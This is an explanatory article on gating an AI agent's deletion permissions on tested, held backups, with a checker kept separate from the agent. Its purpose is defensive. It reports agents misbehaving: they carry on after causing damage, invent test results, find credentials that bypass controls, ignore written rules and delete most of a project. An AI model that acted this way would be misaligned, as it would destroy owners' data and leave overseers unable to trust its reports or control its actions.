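Testing everything continuously can be impossible for a very large service. Google calculates that one machine reading 700 petabytes at 300 megabytes a second would need about eight decades. A thousand machines could finish in about 27 days if engineers divided the data evenly and the machines didn't slow each other down. Google recommends checking for the most disastrous faults every day and running stricter checks less often. Even so, the daily checks use a significant share of Gmail's computing resources and can slow the service for users. Engineers once reduced the competition for disks by 60% without much loss of coverage, so the first version of a check may use far more resources than it needs to.

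Most companies have far less data. DataTalks.Club needs roughly half an hour of database time a night. A company that can't restore every database daily could restore the most important ones every day and the rest in rotation.

Test copies create a privacy risk because they contain the same personal data as the live system, often with less protection. A restored copy of the subscription company's system might also charge every customer again if it starts its billing program. Test copies therefore need an isolated network without access to payment or e-mail services. A program can run the checks there and report only counts and error messages, so nobody has to look at the records. Hiding names and addresses before the check is less useful because the check can then no longer verify those fields.

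Any deadline for erasing data also applies to the test copies. AWS customers can keep a test copy for up to 168 hours, so if a test restores a backup on the last day before it is due to be deleted, the data can survive for up to another week. AWS uses a label to find the copies it has to delete, and if someone removes the label, the copy remains until a person deletes it. Someone should regularly look for forgotten copies, and agents should have no access to any of the copies.

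Frequent tests can also produce so many alarms that staff stop reading them. If a company tests 50 databases every day and 1% of the tests fail for harmless reasons, such as a brief network fault, it gets a false alarm every two days on average. Repeating a failed test once before alerting anyone would reduce this to one every 200 days, if the harmless failures are independent. Google warns that the cause of an intermittent failure can disappear within minutes, so the testing program should save the details of the first attempt even if the second succeeds.

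Checks that are too strict cause similar trouble. Google found that engineers abandon a check if it fails after ordinary, correct changes to the software. It recommends checking only for problems that would be devastating for users, and giving on-call engineers written instructions and tools for investigating each alarm. For the subscription company, a missing table of cancellations is worth waking someone at night, but a row count 1% below the forecast can wait until morning.

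## Letting an agent's permissions depend on current proof of undo

Restore tests and expiry checks usually report their results to backup staff. A program could also use those results to decide what an agent may do without asking. The agent could delete data on its own only while current evidence shows that someone could restore it. Without that evidence, the deletion would count as irreversible, even if the agent had made the same kind of deletion without asking a day earlier.

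### The procedure

A separate program, the checker, runs these steps before any action that changes or deletes data:

```
CHECK(action):
    resources = everything the action might change or delete
    if the list may be incomplete:
        return NOT PROVED

    needed = time until the review ends + restore time + margin

    for each resource:
        copy = latest restore point that contains the resource
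        return NOT PROVED if
            there is no such copy, or
            no recent restore test has passed, or
            the copy expires within "needed", even with a hold, or
            the agent can delete the copy or release its hold
        place a hold on the copy for longer than "needed"
        if the backup store does not confirm the hold:
            return NOT PROVED

    return PROVED

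AFTER(action):
    every day until a reviewer accepts the change or finishes undoing it:
        repeat the checks on each copy
        if one fails, alert the reviewer
    release the holds
```

If the result is NOT PROVED, the checker releases any holds it has already placed, and the agent has to ask a person, wait or give up. Asking makes sense if the person can examine the change properly. Waiting is better if someone can supply the missing proof, for example by making and testing a fresh copy. The agent should give up if the change could cause a loss the company could not bear.

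The checker needs a confirmed hold on the backup copy before the agent acts, because a cleanup job might otherwise delete it between the check and the action. A lock that nobody can shorten also counts as a hold. The inequality for the undo window assumes the worst case for a whole backup schedule, but the checker can read the expiry date of a specific copy.

PROVED means only that someone could bring the data back. The deletion could still close a shop for an afternoon, so the agent's other limits stay in force.

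### A Friday deletion reviewed on Monday

Suppose an agent at the subscription company plans to delete a disk volume of closed support tickets at 16:00 on a Friday. The tickets no longer change. A reviewer will finish checking the agent's work by 12:00 on Monday, 68 hours later. A restore takes two hours, and the company adds a margin of 12 hours in case the review is late or the first restore fails. The copy therefore has to last more than 82 hours.

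| | 48-hour soft delete | Tested copy with a 14-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 82 hours | 82 hours |
| Time the copy lasts | 48 hours | 336 hours |
| Result | Not proved, 34 hours short | Proved, 254 hours to spare |

With only the soft delete, the company loses the volume for good at 16:00 on Sunday, 17 hours before the reviewer starts work. The simplest remedy is for the agent to wait until 09:00 on Monday to delete the volume. The copy then has to last only 17 hours, and the soft delete keeps it long enough. With the held copy, the agent can delete the volume on Friday, and the company could still restore it if the review were ten days late.

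The check's result also depends on what the volume contains. If it held the table of cancelled customers, Monday's billing run might charge those customers before the reviewer finished. The list of affected resources would then have to include their bank accounts, for which the company has no restore point, so the check would fail despite the 14-day hold.

### Which parts exist

The full procedure is an untested proposal, but products and research systems already contain most of its parts. The closest system is a gateway between agents and a PostgreSQL database, described in Backstop's *Safety model*. Before a critical command, such as deleting a whole table, the gateway requires a valid snapshot of the table that is at most five minutes old by default. It also requires a recent signal from the program that makes the snapshots. If either is missing, it blocks the command even if a person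 has approved it. This guards against someone in a hurry approving a deletion because they believe there is a recent backup, when the snapshot program stopped half an hour ago.

The gateway's conditions do not include an expiry date, a hold or a passed restore test, although Backstop's *Production checklist* tells operators to run recovery drills at least once. Waghmare and Sufi require a declared lifetime for each saved copy. Comparing that lifetime with the date of a review, and making permission depend on a recent restore test, appear to be new.

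Amazon's locked storage already provides copies that an agent cannot delete, and Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* describes similar backups for its data warehouse. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature to undo agents' changes to files, databases, configurations and code.

Other systems *stage* changes, holding them back until someone or something accepts them. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's customers can review a list of changes to a project before any take effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies an agent's file changes to a temporary copy and queues its outgoing messages. At the end of the task, the software examines everything together. It commits the work only if it can still reverse the local changes and has not yet released anything to the outside.

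In 45 test workflows that each contained a harmful effect, Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect became final, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so its advantage is probably smaller elsewhere. When work failed and had to be rolled back, the agent's task could continue after all 15 of Cordon's rollbacks but after none of those with Git's restore command, which typically left 73 differences in the files. Cordon can't undo a change it has already committed, so undoing harm noticed later still requires a backup.

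### Keeping the checker separate from the agent

The agent should not supply the evidence, because it may not know that anything has gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and made false statements, such as inventing test results, in 11%. People are more likely to report striking failures, so these shares may not hold for agents' mistakes in general.

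The checker can test most of its conditions by comparing dates or permissions, which doesn't require an AI model. Shah and Kathrotia recommend checks that don't use a model where possible, because text planted in a file or on a web page can mislead a model that reads it. Listing everything that a complicated command might change is harder. A model could help, but it should only be able to add resources to the list, not remove them.

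Approvals and test results belong in a store that the agent cannot modify. Shah and Kathrotia point out that rolling back an agent also removes part of its session history, so any approvals recorded there could disappear.

The rules need the same protection. If an agent could change the required time from 82 hours to 8, the checker would apply the new rule correctly and record nothing unusual. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, found that independently held evidence of the policy can expose such violations, even after the action. They also recommend testing a system like this on cases where it must let the agent continue as well as cases where it must refuse. Otherwise, a checker that refused everything would pass.

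A separate checker works only if the agent cannot bypass it. If an agent has its own database password, Backstop cannot stop it and can only detect the direct connection and raise an alarm. An agent may also find such a password or token by itself, as happened at PocketOS. It is safer if the agent has no permission to delete anything and the checker carries out each approved deletion. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, similarly stages an agent's changes and rejects any attempt by the agent's own programs to commit them.

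### When the evidence goes stale

Zhang and Liu base permission on the evidence available when the decision is made, not on a permanent label on a saved state. Under such a rule, a passed restore test counts only for a limited time. If a backup breaks once every two years on average and a company accepts a 1% risk of an unnoticed fault, the company should ignore tests more than a week old.

Some events should immediately invalidate the proof, such as a database upgrade, a new encryption key or a change to the retention settings. These changes can be easy to miss. Replit's *data recovery* says that some plans keep up to 28 days of recovery history, but a customer who moves to the Core plan keeps at most 7. Moving to Core could therefore invalidate a proof that relied on 14 days of history.

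As the evidence weakens, the agent's permissions shrink until someone renews it. A company might use these levels:

| Evidence | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| All checks are current | Change or delete the data they cover |
| The last passed restore test is too old | Read data and add new records |
| A restore test has failed, or the backup store is unreachable | Read data and prepare changes on a copy |

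Backstop's *How it works* describes a simpler version. If the snapshot program crashes or the storage is unavailable, the gateway blocks all critical commands.

A missing test should have milder consequences than a failed one. If last night's test did not run, the previous pass can stand until it reaches its age limit. If the test ran and failed twice, the permission should end at once. A checker that stopped every agent after each brief network fault would soon annoy people into switching it off. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

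Evidence can also go stale after the action, while the change is waiting for review. It is then too late to withdraw the permission, but the daily checks give staff a chance to bring the review forward or make another copy of the held data.

### Objections and replies

The checker may not be able to list everything an action will touch, since a routine command can run a script that changes unrelated files. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately broad list of what a tool might touch and narrows it once the result shows what was involved. The list starts broad because missing an item can let a harmful conflict through, while including extra items only delays other work. The safe starting point for the checker is everything the agent has permission to change, so narrower permissions make it easier to prove that an undo would work.

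With staging, the software can instead run the command first and see what it changed. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which ordinary commands had hidden destructive effects, such as a code-checking program that deleted source files. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent which files had changed. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it treated the damage as normal, but the real files were still intact because the user had not yet accepted the changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and damage would be harder to spot in a large one.

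Another objection is that many small reversible steps can add up to a change that nobody can untangle. An undo can protect later work by skipping any database row that someone has changed since the agent's edit, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, but a person then has to sort out that row. Suppose an agent wrongly edits 500 rows, and each row has a 1% chance per day of being changed by someone else. An undo after three days would leave about 15 rows for a person to sort out, and an undo after 30 days would leave about 130.

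The remedy is to limit how many changes an agent can make before a review, and how long those changes can go unreviewed. The checker should also assess a task as a whole. Chen and colleagues describe a cleanup that an ordinary sandbox would have allowed, because every file was in a permitted folder. Cordon stopped it because the total number of deletions exceeded a limit.

The agent itself can be hard to reset. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, servers running AI models kept internal data from an abandoned attempt after the attempt's text was removed. The leftover data changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the internal data solved the problem every time.

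Holds can conflict with the duty to erase personal data. Suppose a company promises to erase data within 90 days of a request, soft-deletes it for 30 days and keeps backups for another 30. The data is normally gone by day 60. If someone places a 14-day hold on the last backup just before it expires, the data survives until day 74, which is still within the 90 days. To be sure of keeping its promise, the company has to count the longest permitted hold in its retention period. It can also reduce the conflict by holding a copy of one table instead of the whole database. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests setting retention by type of action and preserving selected records when a dispute begins. If a dispute outlasts the 90 days, the company has to decide whether erasing the data or preserving it takes priority.

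Checks also slow the work, though comparing dates takes almost no time and the restore tests can run overnight. Waiting for approval and losing useful work are larger drawbacks. When people approved every risky request in Chen and colleagues' tests, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 22.7%. Blocking actions can prevent useful work, as it probably did in Kang and colleagues' retail tests.

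Staging seems to interrupt people less. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with Zhong and colleagues' file system and 0.9 without it, with almost the same success rate. But these figures don't include the time users spend reviewing the staged changes at the end.

Outside effects such as e-mails and payments remain irreversible, so the checker can never return PROVED for them. Software can still hold them back until the rest of the task has passed its checks. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. Holding an effect back works only if someone has correctly labelled the tool as irreversible and the agent can continue without a reply. Hotel reservations need a reply, so Atomix makes them immediately and cancels them if the task fails, possibly for a fee.

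### Simpler policies

Narrow permissions take the least effort of any protection, and they don't depend on evidence that can become outdated. They would have saved PocketOS's database. But the system has to enforce them, because an agent can ignore a written instruction not to delete tables. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching technical control. Narrow permissions don't help when deletion is the agent's job. An agent that removes duplicate records needs permission to delete, and it may delete the wrong ones.

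Another simple policy is to require a person's approval for every deletion, but people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Since 14 August 2026, this check has replaced individual approvals by default in new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans.

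The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than real owners. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automated check is better. But even if owners were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

At the testers' rate, approval would let through 86 of 100 dangerous deletions. If a company instead relied on an undo that works 95% of the time, and someone noticed every mistake before the copy expired, only five of the 100 would be permanent. The 95% is invented, and assuming that someone notices every mistake is optimistic, but the comparison shows why a tested undo can be more useful than another approval prompt. Approval is more useful for a few important decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users might consider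 a checker's requests as carefully as they do plans if it asked only when it could not prove that an action could be undone, and gave the reason.

Working only on copies protects data best, because the original stays unchanged until someone accepts the result. Some databases offer this through *branches*, writable copies that share their unchanged data with the original. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database provider, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

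Branching is still slow for the most demanding uses. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. In Dolt, reading data became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system could handle all the test workloads at scale. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch. But these workloads can involve hundreds or thousands of branches for a single task, and a company that needs only one can probably wait a minute for it.

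Backups are still necessary when an agent works on a copy of the data. Someone has to merge the agent's result with changes other people have made to the live data in the meantime, and a reviewer may accept a mistake that nobody notices for weeks.

A small company should probably start by narrowing the agent's permissions, letting it work on copies where possible, and keeping a tested backup that it cannot delete. The full procedure is worth building for agents that have to delete live data when nobody is available to review the deletion.
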